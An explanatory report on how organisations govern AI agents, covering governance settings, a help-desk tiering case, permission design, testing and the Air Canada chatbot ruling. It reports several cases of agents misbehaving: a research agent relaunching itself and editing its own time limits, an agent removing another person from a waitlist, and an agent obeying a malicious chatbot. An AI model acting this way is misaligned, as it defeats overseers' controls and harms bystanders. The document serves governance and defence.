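# Governing AI agents inside a single organisation: configuration, deployment and accountability

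## What one organisation controls when it runs AI agents

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Organisations use agents to answer IT tickets, write code, turn documents into database records and deal with customers. Because an agent chooses its own steps, it can reset a password, pay an invoice or delete a database without anyone having specified that action beforehand. Someone therefore has to decide what the agent may do, watch what it does, stop it if necessary and answer for the result. People in the field call this governing an agent. An organisation that runs all its own agents can do most of this work alone. It loses some of that control when a supplier runs the agent, or when the agent deals with customers and other companies, who may have agents of their own.

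### The parts of an agent and the choices they leave open

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness is the program that runs the agent's loop. It turns the model's text into actions, feeds the outcomes back to the model, and can pause for a person's approval. The scaffold adds tools, memory and connections to other services. The loop is what defines an agent, so a pipeline that only passes each document through a language model and writes the answer to a spreadsheet does not count as one, however capable the model. *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*, an announcement from Gradient Institute, the Australian research body where Reid and colleagues work, contrasts a chatbot, which answers and waits, with an agent, which checks what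 its action did and changes its approach if something went wrong.

The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an agent under its own authority, needs a finer list. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, names eight components: the model, its instructions, its memory, its planning, its tools, the protocols that connect it to tools and other agents, the controls on it, and the logs. Most of these are things somebody chooses. For an insurer that sets up an agent to handle claims, the choices run roughly as follows:

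- which model to use, and when to accept a new version of it;
- what the instructions say about the agent's role, and whether they lay down a fixed procedure for each claim or leave the agent to use its judgement;
- what the agent remembers from one claim to the next;
- which tools it gets and with what permissions (reading the policy database is one thing, writing to it or sending a payment another);
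- which other agents it may pass work to, and in what format;
- where a person must approve a step, and which automatic filters check what goes in and comes out;
- what the logs record, and who reads them.

The model version belongs on the list. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that an update can change the behaviour of a whole group of agents, so any updated agent needs fresh testing.

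Together these choices make up the agent's configuration. Deployment means putting the configured agent to work in a particular setting. Here the organisation also decides who may send it tasks, how many copies run at once, how quickly to widen its use after a trial, and who can switch it off. Switching an agent off can be complicated because some agents can start others. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running unseen after someone has shut down the agent that launched them. It is again up to the deployer to build in a remedy, either a shutdown signal that passes down the chain or a time limit on every copy.

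IMDA describes what an agent can do in terms of its action-space, which is everything its tools and permissions technically allow, and its autonomy, which is how far it decides its own steps without human approval. An agent can have much of one and little of the other. A claims agent with read-only access may be free to choose how it investigates but unable to move money, while an agent that can pay claims may have to follow a written procedure line by line. IMDA grades human involvement in four steps. At the tightest, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent and a person work together, and the agent needs approval at significant points such as writing to a database. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical moments, such as before a payment above a set amount. At the loosest, a person merely observes and perhaps audits the work afterwards. The right grade for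 a task depends largely on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it.

An organisation can control what an agent is able to do more firmly than what it thinks. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues advise organisations to focus on the agent's actions, much as a firm caps an analyst's spending authority without policing the analyst's reasoning. They give the example of The AI Scientist, a research agent that Lu and colleagues described in 2024 and ran with very little sandboxing (isolation from the rest of the computer). In one run, the agent wrote code that relaunched itself, and the processes multiplied until a person stepped in. In another, it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit. One system in one laboratory is weak evidence about agents in general, but a time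 limit doesn't reliably constrain an agent that can rewrite it. The deployer could have put the limit somewhere the agent had no permission to change.

Each tool an organisation withholds makes the agent less useful. Withholding tools is least effective for agents that operate an ordinary computer and browser, because they can do nearly anything a person could do at the same desk.

### Failure under full control

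*Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025) deals with the most favourable case for governance, in which one organisation configures and deploys every agent. The agents share infrastructure, follow common rules on access and resources, and interact only with authenticated participants. In a typical system, a personnel agent processes a new employee's hire, an IT agent opens the accounts and a finance agent sets up the pay. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the study and presented it as part of its work on emerging AI risks for Australia.

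Reid and colleagues argue that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. In their invented example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent is expert at reading market data but misreads one bar chart, taking 10,500 units for 105,000. The purchasing agent acts on the forecast and places rush orders for ten times the material needed. Each agent after the first does its own job correctly with the number it received. A human buyer might well have questioned the jump, but language models tend to accept what earlier agents pass to them. The manufacturer has all the control a deployer could want, but it cannot correct the error until somebody notices it. Caution does not always help either, because a firm that standardises on one model to make testing easier also gives all its agents the same blind spots. Reid and colleagues conceded in 2025 that they had little data on real failures,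 since companies had only begun to use agents and had reasons to keep quiet about mishaps. Their argument then rested on laboratory studies and on reasoning about how such systems work.

The 2026 report defines terms for tracing such failures. A risk factor is a condition of the deployment that makes failure more likely but is not itself a failure. A failure mode is a specific way the system can fail. Prevention controls act before the failure, either on the risk factor or on the path from it to the failure. Recovery controls detect a failure in progress and limit the damage.

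Suppose the insurer has a triage agent that passes claims to an assessment agent. Describing each claim in free prose is a risk factor. Many claims will still go through without trouble, but a failure occurs when the prose omits the incident date and the assessment agent fills one in instead of asking. The insurer has the power both to prevent this failure and to recover from it. For prevention, Reid and colleagues propose that the handoff (the passing of the task from one agent to the other) use a fixed form with fields for the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents, so that an empty field stops the process. For recovery, the insurer can log what each agent received and inferred, and keep checkpoints from which to restart.

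### Three settings, and one insurer in all of them

In August 2026 Reid and colleagues dropped the assumption of full control. They now sort deployments into three settings by the least governance that any two interacting agents share, regardless of the agents' design, task or number. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a plain-language summary of the report, explains that they sort this way because practitioners and policymakers need to know who can act on a given risk, which depends on how much governance the agents share.

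In the first setting, single-organisation governance (the report's term is "singular governance"), the insurer runs the triage agent, the assessment agent and everything between them, and it holds all the controls. It trusts each agent because it deployed the agent and so knows where it came from. The typical risks arise within the insurer's own system, when errors pass from one agent to another or the agents together do something that none of them does alone.

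The insurer might next let customers send their own agents, such as an AI browser that files a claim for its user, if those customers have accepted its terms of use. This is federated governance, in which several parties run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. Reid and colleagues place Nemo here, an agent at the insurer Allianz that assesses, verifies and resolves simple claims within set procedures. Trust now depends on the shared framework, which binds both sides. The new risks come from agents the insurer doesn't govern. A customer's agent may seek the largest payout it can get, and the insurer cannot inspect its workings. Each side controls its own agent, and the framework controls what passes between them, partly through the terms and partly through technical means such as a common message format or a shared log. Mistakes also become harder to undo, because once money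 or personal data has reached the other side, the insurer needs the recipient's cooperation, a contractual remedy or a court to get it back.

In the third setting, the open environment, anyone can submit a claim through a public web form or an email address, and an agent may have written it. No common authority governs both sender and insurer, so trust has to come from verification. The risks include unidentifiable senders and patterns across many agents that no single company can see. The insurer controls only its own agent, and anything beyond that takes collective action, such as common standards for agent identity. Reid and colleagues see two ways to operate here. The insurer can restrict its agent tightly, for example by letting it turn submitted documents into structured data but giving it no means of paying anyone. Or it can give the agent wide scope and have it deal with other agents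 that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option depends on identity registries and reputation systems that are still largely immature, so the first looks like the only sensible choice at present for a business that handles claims.

| Setting | Part of the system | Who can change it | Who can inspect it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single organisation | Triage and assessment agents | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
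| Federated | Insurer's claims agent | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Federated | Customer's agent | Customer and its supplier | Customer and its supplier | Customer; the insurer can only cut off access |
| Federated | Terms of use and message format | Insurer, which wrote them | Both sides | Insurer can close the channel; customer can leave |
| Open | Insurer's intake agent | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
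| Open | Sender's agent, if there is one | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it; the insurer can only refuse what arrives |

The rows for the insurer's own agents need qualifying where an AI vendor runs the agent or the model behind it. Reid and colleagues treat the insurer and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent, and they leave the system in the first setting. That seems right about the insurer's authority but overstates its direct control. The insurer can cancel the service, but it may have to ask the vendor for a log or a change to the model. Contract and law determine how duties are divided between the deployer and the provider, the organisation that builds or supplies the agent.

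### Boundaries inside the firm, and boundaries that move

Because the three settings classify pairs of agents, one company can be in all three at once. It can also be in the second without dealing with any outsider, because Reid and colleagues use "organisation" to mean any unit with governing authority, whether a whole business, a division or a team. Their examples include productivity agents that work across business units under federated governance. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, by contrast, puts every system for purely internal use in the first setting, including a help desk that serves several teams.

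These placements conflict, but the definition suggests a way to settle a given case, which is to check whether anyone has authority over both agents and is in a position to use it. If the insurer's motor and health divisions each configure their own agents, and no one at head office could change or stop both, the company has a federation, whatever its organisation chart looks like. The distinction matters especially for confidential data. In 2025 Reid and colleagues pointed out that an agent with proper access to personnel or legal records can pass parts of them to an agent in another department in the course of doing its job, even if everyone's access settings are correct.

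The outer boundary is even less stable. Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation enters the federated or open setting through its own deployment decisions, not through advances in its technology. They also warn that a firm may misclassify a system it built to deal with human customers or suppliers. Once a customer uses an AI browser, or a supplier uses an agent for its side of the exchange, the system includes an agent that the firm does not govern. The firm therefore decides whether to open a channel but has limited control over what comes through it. It could offer separate interfaces for people and agents, but an undeclared agent can use the one meant for people, and CAPTCHAs stop capable agents less and less often.

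Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups for their snapshot of mid-2026. They found mostly internal agents whose output staff could review, plus tightly limited agents that dealt with customers. Hardly any firm had deliberately linked agents across departments. When agents affected one another, they often did so by accident, through a shared document, calendar or codebase. On that evidence, most firms are still in the first setting by design, and they are most likely to leave it when a customer uses an agent to deal with them.

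### Four practices under strain

A deployer relies on four practices in every setting, and all four get harder as the number of agents grows and as boundaries separate the agents.

Attribution means establishing which agent caused an outcome and which principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for, was responsible for that agent. For a single agent this only requires keeping records, but when several are involved the record is spread across their separate contexts. Sometimes no single step was decisive, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. An insurer that runs its own agents can deal with much of this by keeping complete logs and giving every running copy a separate identity. Its logs don't cover what happens inside another company, unless the two have agreed on shared identities and records that can be linked. In the open environment, no body has the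 authority to issue identities to all agents, and an agent that behaves badly can return under a new name.

Authorisation means ensuring that each action an agent takes rests on a valid mandate from a principal. It is weakest when agents delegate to one another. For example, an agent that is not allowed to make payments can ask one that is, and the second agent treats the request as already approved. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every privileged action and narrowing it each time it is delegated.

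Oversight means that people can see what agents do, understand it and intervene. Inside one firm, the problem is volume, because a reviewer who faces hundreds of approval requests soon stops reading them. Between firms, visibility is also a problem, because a company may watch its own agent closely and miss a pattern that involves other companies' agents, such as prices that drift upward together.

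Evaluation is testing whether an agent or a system of agents is fit for its purpose, before and during use. Because failures arise between agents, the insurer has to test the assembled system over many rounds. It can do this with its own agents, but it needs a customer's help to put the customer's agent into its test environment. Any substitutes it builds will be only as good as its guesses about how customers' agents behave.

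### How far an agent resembles an employee

As Reid and colleagues point out, some of this will be familiar to anyone who has run a department. Organisations have long had to coordinate imperfect people. They give each role the fewest permissions it needs, separate duties so that nobody can both initiate and approve a large payment, keep audit trails, and check their suppliers. These practices all carry over to agents, so a company that already has them need not invent a new discipline.

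The comparison fails first on speed. An error can pass through a chain of agents before a person has opened the alert, so escalating problems to a manager is too slow, and the organisation has to set limits beforehand.

A firm can start a thousand instances of an agent from one specification, and a flaw in that specification appears in all of them at once, which would never happen with a thousand clerks. This weakens even the separation of duties, because an approving agent built on the same model as the agent it checks may share its errors. Using a different model only partly solves the problem. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

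The third difference is that penalties don't deter an agent. An employee who breaks the rules risks dismissal or a lawsuit, and usually knows the firm's unwritten standards anyway. An agent has only the standards someone has given it. Reid and colleagues consider treating an agent somewhat like an apprentice, whose scope grows as evidence of good work builds up, but they note that the accountability would not be equivalent, because nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable. In their 2026 report, they therefore ask for an identifiable person or body to answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits placed on it. Inside the deployer, this is the agent's accountable owner, a named person who needs enough technical knowledge to understand how the agent is set up and how it can fail. In 2025, Reid and colleagues doubted that current managers of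 people had that knowledge.

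## An IT help-desk agent: deciding what it may do

Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, has an AI agent that receives every IT request its staff make. Employees file a ticket when, for example, they forget a password or two systems stop exchanging data. The agent reads the ticket, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Dayos built the agent, runs it and employs the people who use it, so the company had almost complete freedom to decide what the agent may do.

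The company explains its decisions in a case study for Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA first issued the framework in January 2026 and revised it in May, after more than 60 companies commented. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's risks before they deploy it, keep people accountable for it, apply technical controls from design through to daily use, and equip users to use it responsibly. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the May revision includes case studies on all four areas.

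Companies and agencies supplied these accounts of their own work. Dayos also has a commercial interest in its account because it sells Hero, the platform its agent runs on. In a May press release, Dayos (2026) presented the framework as a checklist for buyers and mentioned that eligible customers in Singapore can recover 30 to 50 per cent of the cost of AI projects from the government. The case is therefore better evidence of how a firm can reason about an agent's limits than of how well those limits work.

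### Scoring the tickets

Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Severity and reversibility | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
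| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolve the ticket, with the employee confirming its proposal |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Changes to accounting tables, faulty links between systems | Investigate and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | High severity, hard to reverse | Releases of live software, security changes, permission changes | Nothing; people do the work |

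A password reset is the easy case because a mistake only locks an employee out for a few minutes, until someone resets the password again. The employee is also better placed than an engineer to say whether the reset solved the problem. The agent therefore proposes a fix, the employee confirms or objects, and the agent adjusts until the ticket closes, all without an engineer. The agent records how it classified each ticket and how confident it was, and a designated reviewer audits a sample "biweekly", which presumably means every two weeks.

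This score assumes the right person is asking. An impostor who requests a reset of the finance director's password will confirm the agent's proposal. A second reset would lock the impostor out again but wouldn't recover any files they had copied. So the ticket is low-risk only if a separate check, such as a code sent to the employee's phone, establishes who filed it. A firm might also put administrators' accounts in a higher tier.

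The accounting example concerns the chart of accounts, the list of categories in which a company records its income, spending, assets and debts. If the agent puts a new office's rent category under the wrong heading, someone can correct the table in a minute, but they also have to find the rent payments recorded in the meantime and perhaps reissue a report. The mistake is therefore moderately severe and only partly reversible. Review is practical because one person can read one proposed change. In this tier the agent uses ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with action. It checks logs, queries the connected systems, identifies the probable cause of the problem and writes a summary with a proposed fix, which a qualified engineer must approve before anything is changed.

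If the agent could change permissions, it might mistakenly give a contractor access to personnel files. Dayos could withdraw the access, but the contractor might already have read the files. Severity is high and reversibility is low, so the agent may not make these changes. A person could review a permission change about as easily as an accounting update, which suggests that the decision rested on the first two questions. Dayos says it will reconsider specific tier 3 tasks once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective in real use.

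The boundary between the tiers is less clear than the table suggests. Granting an access request usually means changing someone's permissions, yet Dayos puts access requests in tier 1 and permission changes in tier 3. Perhaps the agent may grant access that the company has already approved for a given job, while only people may change what a job allows. The agent has to apply whatever rule there is, because it classifies the tickets. If it mistakes a tier 3 request for a tier 1 request, no engineer will see the ticket before the agent acts on it. The auditor may find the error two weeks later, if the sample includes that ticket.

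Dayos's questions also leave out how likely the agent is to make a mistake. IMDA assesses risk by both likelihood and impact, and it lists conditions that raise the likelihood, including complex tasks, exposure to untrusted outside data and several agents interacting. A single error in tier 1 does little harm, but this tier covers most of the tickets. An agent that got one in five of them wrong would count as safe under Dayos's scoring, even though it would be doing the job badly.

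### Narrowing action-space and autonomy separately

Dayos keeps tier 3 work out of the agent's action-space. In tier 2, it restricts the agent's autonomy instead, so the agent may investigate as it sees fit but cannot act on its findings without an engineer.

A firm could narrow only the action-space of an agent that works on the accounting tables by removing its permission to write to them. The agent could still examine every table and follow any line of enquiry, but it could produce only a report. The firm could instead narrow only the agent's autonomy by keeping the write permission and prescribing a procedure: confirm that the finance department requested the change, compare the old and new entries, ask for approval, change one row and stop.

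In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope of an agent's actions affects how much damage a mistake can do, while its autonomy affects how likely a mistake is. If a wrong entry would be intolerable, the firm should remove the write permission, because even a careful procedure will sometimes fail. If errors are minor but frequent, a stricter procedure will help more. Both restrictions make more work for staff, since a smaller action-space sends more tickets to people and less autonomy takes up reviewers' time.

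### Limits in the prompt and limits in software

Dayos could forbid permission changes by writing "never change permissions" in the agent's instructions. It could also set up its access system to reject any such change from the agent's account. Both methods would normally have the same result.

Instructions and access systems limit the agent at different points. A language model reads its instructions as text, together with the ticket and everything else in its input, and then generates a next step. An instruction makes a forbidden step less likely, but other text can outweigh it. Someone might write in a ticket that the IT director has waived the rule for today, or the instruction might lose its influence over a long task. The access system checks the step after the model has chosen it and before it is carried out. It compares the account, the tool and the requested change with a fixed rule,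 so the wording of the ticket does not affect the check.

IMDA therefore prefers limits in software, particularly for riskier actions. It warns that safeguards in a prompt "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'", and that different users tend to write them differently. Likewise, if an agent must follow fixed steps, a developer can build the sequence into the program instead of prompting the model to follow it. Dayos says it builds Hero's controls into the software, so that an unauthorised tool call fails regardless of the agent's reasoning. If that is right, the access system would stop a permission change that the agent had wrongly put in tier 1.

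Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data-privacy infrastructure, applies the idea to a payroll agent that works out salaries, checks expense claims and prepares the monthly bank transfer. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, the rates for government contributions, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total transfer, which is base salary plus a margin. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer's hardware, then checks each action the agent attempts against the credential. It blocks and logs any action outside the limits.

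The same protected area holds the salaries, identity numbers and bank details. The agent sees only reference codes and the reasons an item needs attention, so a malicious expense claim cannot make it reveal a salary it never received. Terminal 3 says this design eliminates the risk. That is fair for leaks through the agent, but the design doesn't cover faults in the hardware or the credential.

Suppose base salaries total $400,000 and the director adds a margin of $20,000, making the ceiling $420,000. The hardware will block a transfer of $450,000 whatever reasons the agent gives, but it will allow a $5,000 overpayment that breaks no other rule. A software limit enforces only what someone has thought to specify, and the director could enter the wrong ceiling.

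Software can also limit what an agent reads. Cyber Sierra, which makes an agent that fills in security questionnaires, found during development that the agent used expired documents. The team labelled each document with its version and expiry date and had software select only the current ones. A prompt telling the agent to ignore old documents would have relied on the model to exclude them.

Harmful content takes too many forms for a fixed filter to catch, and IMDA accepts that another model may be the best way to detect it. For less reliable limits, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, did this with an agent that answers questions from the public. The company told the agent what not to disclose and restricted the data it could use, and employees also check each outside message before the agent sees it.

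### Identity, permissions and the person behind them

An access system can enforce these limits only if it can identify the agent making a request. The IT department would therefore start by giving the help-desk agent its own identity, with a cryptographic key that other systems can verify.

The department then records the agent's accountable owner, who has to be named from the start. IMDA would also accept a department or a supervising agent as the owner, but a named person is better. When a whole department is responsible, nobody in particular has to respond, and a supervising agent needs an owner too.

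Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its tasks require. A help-desk agent might reset the passwords of ordinary staff accounts, read error logs, and read but not change the chart of accounts. IMDA recommends that permissions expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and that the agent be unable to transfer them, since an agent that can lend its permissions to another can get round most other limits.

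IMDA adds a rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. An employee who may not open the payroll table should not get its contents by asking the agent. The agent can still reset passwords in the company directory for employees who can't do it themselves, because its authority comes from the IT manager who assigned it that role, and the employee only makes a request. When the agent looks for a document on an employee's behalf, however, it should see only what that employee may see. For this reason, IMDA wants the record to distinguish between an agent acting in its own role and an agent acting for a particular user.

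Shared credentials destroy that record. Suppose two engineers and three agents all use one service account called "helpdesk", and one of them uses it to give a contractor access to the personnel files. The log contains only the time, the change and the word "helpdesk", so nobody can tell from it which of the five made the change or who asked for it. If the firm suspends the account, it stops all five. Letting an agent use an engineer's own login is no better, because the log then names the engineer for what the agent did. Reid and colleagues advise against both practices. They also point out that even when an agent has its own identity, its actions can't be traced to a person if it serves many users and nobody records which user each task was for.

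As the number of agents grows, the firm needs a central register of their identities and permissions. IMDA calls growth that nobody manages centrally "agent sprawl". The firm then loses track of where its agents came from, and older agents may not work properly with newer ones. Stability Solutions already runs 26 agents across nearly all its functions. IMDA also recommends several narrow agents over a single all-powerful one, which adds to the number that each need an identity, an owner and a review. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, is building a register on a larger scale, covering the agents that public bodies deploy and the officers responsible for them, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

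The register also makes it possible to withdraw an agent's authority. If the help-desk agent starts behaving oddly, its owner should be able to cancel its permissions without affecting anyone else's. If the system checks permissions only when a task begins, an agent that started at 10:00 can carry on after its owner revokes its access at 10:02. Reid and colleagues say that in long chains of delegated work, a revocation has to interrupt agents mid-task.

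Reid and colleagues consider existing standards mature enough to link each agent to an accountable person. IMDA is more cautious about agents that serve several people with different rights. It is also more cautious about permissions that change with the task, because most current authorisation systems work with fixed permissions. A firm with a simple help-desk agent can avoid most of these difficulties, so it has little excuse for using a shared account.

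### Testing, gradual release and later changes

IMDA recommends testing an agent before release to see whether it completes its tasks, follows the firm's procedures, uses the right tools correctly and handles errors. For a help desk, a tester might disguise a permission change as a routine access request, then check which tools the agent called as well as what it replied.

How an agent completes a task matters as much as whether it does. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent given the task of booking a gym class in Australia. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that asked only whether the agent had booked the class could have missed this. IMDA's testing kit, released in October 2026, also covers how an agent carried out its task, including what information it used and whether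 it respected its permissions.

Testers also need to repeat each test, because the same agent can respond differently to the same ticket. If a fault occurs in one run out of 50, a single run will miss it 98 per cent of the time. Testers need about 150 independent runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, hired the consultancy Knovel Engineering to test whether its internal agent kept data from people who had no right to it. The tests used seven user accounts and covered four areas of the business. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and steered long conversations towards forbidden material, for example by asking about a hotel's revenue from an account with access only to property data. They compared the answers with those authorised users received. They also gave the agent partly correct guesses at its hidden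 instructions to see whether it would complete them.

Testing cannot catch every problem, so IMDA also recommends releasing agents gradually. In October 2025 GovTech released two coding assistants to its own employees only, for use on less critical systems and with no connection to outside tool servers. During this phase it set up central logging and a list of approved servers, and had testers attack the safeguards. By May 2026 it was starting to extend the assistants to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow. A help desk could similarly start with status enquiries from one department.

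After release, somebody has to decide which changes require a new review. IMDA suggests a light review for small prompt edits, a full review for a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate reassessment of risk for changes that affect high-stakes decisions. Dayos could need full reviews often. In a June press release, Dayos (2026) said that Hero relies mainly on Google's Gemini model, which Google can update. A light review for prompt edits is sensible if software enforces the important limits. But if the only rule against changing permissions is in a prompt, a small edit could remove it.

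### Evidence that the measures work

Dayos reports that it replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Neither figure measures how carefully the agent works. The company doesn't report an error rate, the results of its audits, or a comparison with a help desk run by people.

Even the number of tickets the agent resolves is uncertain. In the framework, the agent automatically handles all tier 1 tickets, which make up 60 per cent of the total. In its June press release, Dayos said instead that the agent resolves 60 per cent of tier 1 tickets autonomously. If tier 1 is 60 per cent of the total, that would be only 36 of every 100 tickets, rather than 60. Loose wording may explain the difference, but a buyer should ask which figure is right.

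There is better evidence that testing finds faults. Google and several Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer much as a person does. One agent helped people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application didn't need. The logs showed that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. In another trial, an agent sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses because a malicious chatbot had told it to. The testers could then propose remedies such as a list of permitted websites. These trials don't show how much harm the remedies prevent in daily use.

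Some of Dayos's claims are also much easier to check than others. An engineer can test whether the agent can change permissions by having it try and seeing whether the access system rejects the attempt. IMDA recommends this kind of check for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Someone has to review a large sample of real tickets over several months to find out whether the agent classifies them correctly. A deployer can therefore have fairly strong evidence for its software limits from the first day, but evidence about the agent's judgement takes time and depends on honest audits. Outside testers could help with both, and Chee reports that the first five companies received accreditation in October under a programme run by an IMDA subsidiary.

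### When nobody can list the tasks in advance

Dayos could score its tickets because IT requests fall into familiar types. Reid and colleagues argue that this style of approval doesn't suit general-purpose agents. Conventional risk assessment requires a firm to describe each new activity before approving it. Nobody can do that for an agent meant to work like a general office assistant, since its tasks are open-ended and its behaviour varies. Risk assessors refuse to approve what they cannot describe, and many such agents never get beyond the experimental stage. Firms usually respond by restricting the agent until it fits the assessment, which leaves them with an agent for narrow, procedural work.

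A survey of 500 companies by the IT firm Infosys and HfS Research is consistent with this. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports that almost 60 per cent said their most advanced agents perform simple, rules-based tasks. Only 16 per cent had deployed agents across the whole enterprise. But Infosys and HfS Research also blame poor data access, weak governance and security worries, so risk assessment can't fully explain these results. Simple tasks may also be where agents are most useful to many firms at present.

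An organisation can ease the bottleneck by varying the amount of scrutiny. The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels by their freedom and permissions. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle go through an impact assessment, and those higher up may need an architecture review and further testing. This shortens the queue for simple agents but does little for the most capable ones, which must wait until MSD has finished building software that enforces its policies while agents run.

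Reid and colleagues suggest two alternatives, without claiming that either is ready. Under the first, people would approve the agent's plans instead of approving the agent once and for all. For example, a manager might ask an agent to set up IT for a new office. No ticket type covers this, but the agent could propose to create 12 accounts, order 12 software licences and connect the office to the payroll system. A reviewer could assess that list and strike out the payroll connection. Ant International, a payments company, is trying something close to this. Its employees describe a goal in plain language, agree on a written procedure with a workflow-building agent, and only then let it turn the procedure into code.

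An agent may depart from its plan when it meets an obstacle, and a vague step such as "fix the connection" can permit almost anything. Approval is a stronger control if it also sets the agent's permissions. If the plan lists 12 new accounts, the access system allows those 12 and rejects a thirteenth until someone approves a revised plan. Terminal 3's monthly credential already works roughly this way for payroll. But somebody has to read the plans, which would recreate the bottleneck for an agent that does hundreds of different jobs a day.

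The second alternative is to extend trust as evidence builds up. Dayos is leaving room for this in tier 3, where it may hand over particular tasks later. However, showing that mistakes are rare takes a lot of evidence. If an agent completes 300 tasks without an error, and the tasks are independent and typical of future work, the firm can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flawless tasks, which might take a few months to accumulate for password resets but could take years for permission changes. A new model version would put much of the record in doubt, and a clean record on password resets is weak evidence of how the agent would handle permission changes. A good record also doesn't make the agent answerable, so a person still has to be accountable for the decision to give it more freedom.

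The objection is therefore sound where approval depends on a list of tasks, but weaker where it depends on a list of permissions, because a firm can let an agent take on unforeseen tasks and still know that it cannot move money or change anyone's access. The firm largely loses that assurance if the agent controls an ordinary computer with an employee's full rights, since its permissions are then nearly as open-ended as its tasks. The firm would do better to start such an agent on a restricted account and add one permission at a time, with the owner deciding when the agent's record justifies the next one.

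## Air Canada's chatbot and a bank's drafting agents: who answers for an agent

An agent can stay within its permissions and still make a mistake that costs someone money. A customer can ask the company for a refund without knowing which employee wrote the chatbot's instructions. After paying the refund, the company still has to work out whether someone on its staff should have prevented the mistake. Courts have so far found the customer's claim easier to settle than blame among staff, which is especially hard to assign when a person has signed off something an agent wrote.

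### A refund for a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the support chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought full-price tickets to Toronto and back, and applied for the refund on 17 November.

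In February 2023 an airline employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund and offered a $200 coupon (all sums are in Canadian dollars), which Moffatt did not accept.

Moffatt then brought a small claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result.

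Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean "in effect" that the chatbot was a legal person, and people often retell the case as if the airline had said so itself. Taken literally, the argument would also have freed Air Canada from answering for its human staff, although employers ordinarily do answer for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work. Rivers called the submission "remarkable" and held that the airline was responsible for its whole website, including the chatbot.

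The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website over another, or why they should have to check one against the other. Air Canada's third defence relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but it never gave the tribunal the relevant text. A company that supplied the text might get further with that defence.

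Rivers set the damages at $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the award to $812.02. The calculation seems to contain two $10 errors, both in the airline's favour. The damages should have been $670.88 on the decision's own figures.

The case carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the employee who represented the airline offered so little evidence that Rivers never learned what kind of chatbot it was. Moffatt also won on negligence, and Rivers inferred the lack of care from the contradiction between the chatbot and the policy page. A firm with records of its tests and corrections could therefore argue that it had taken reasonable care even though its chatbot got something wrong. This gives deployers another reason to keep such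 records, which a well-run help desk would have anyway.

### Later rulings

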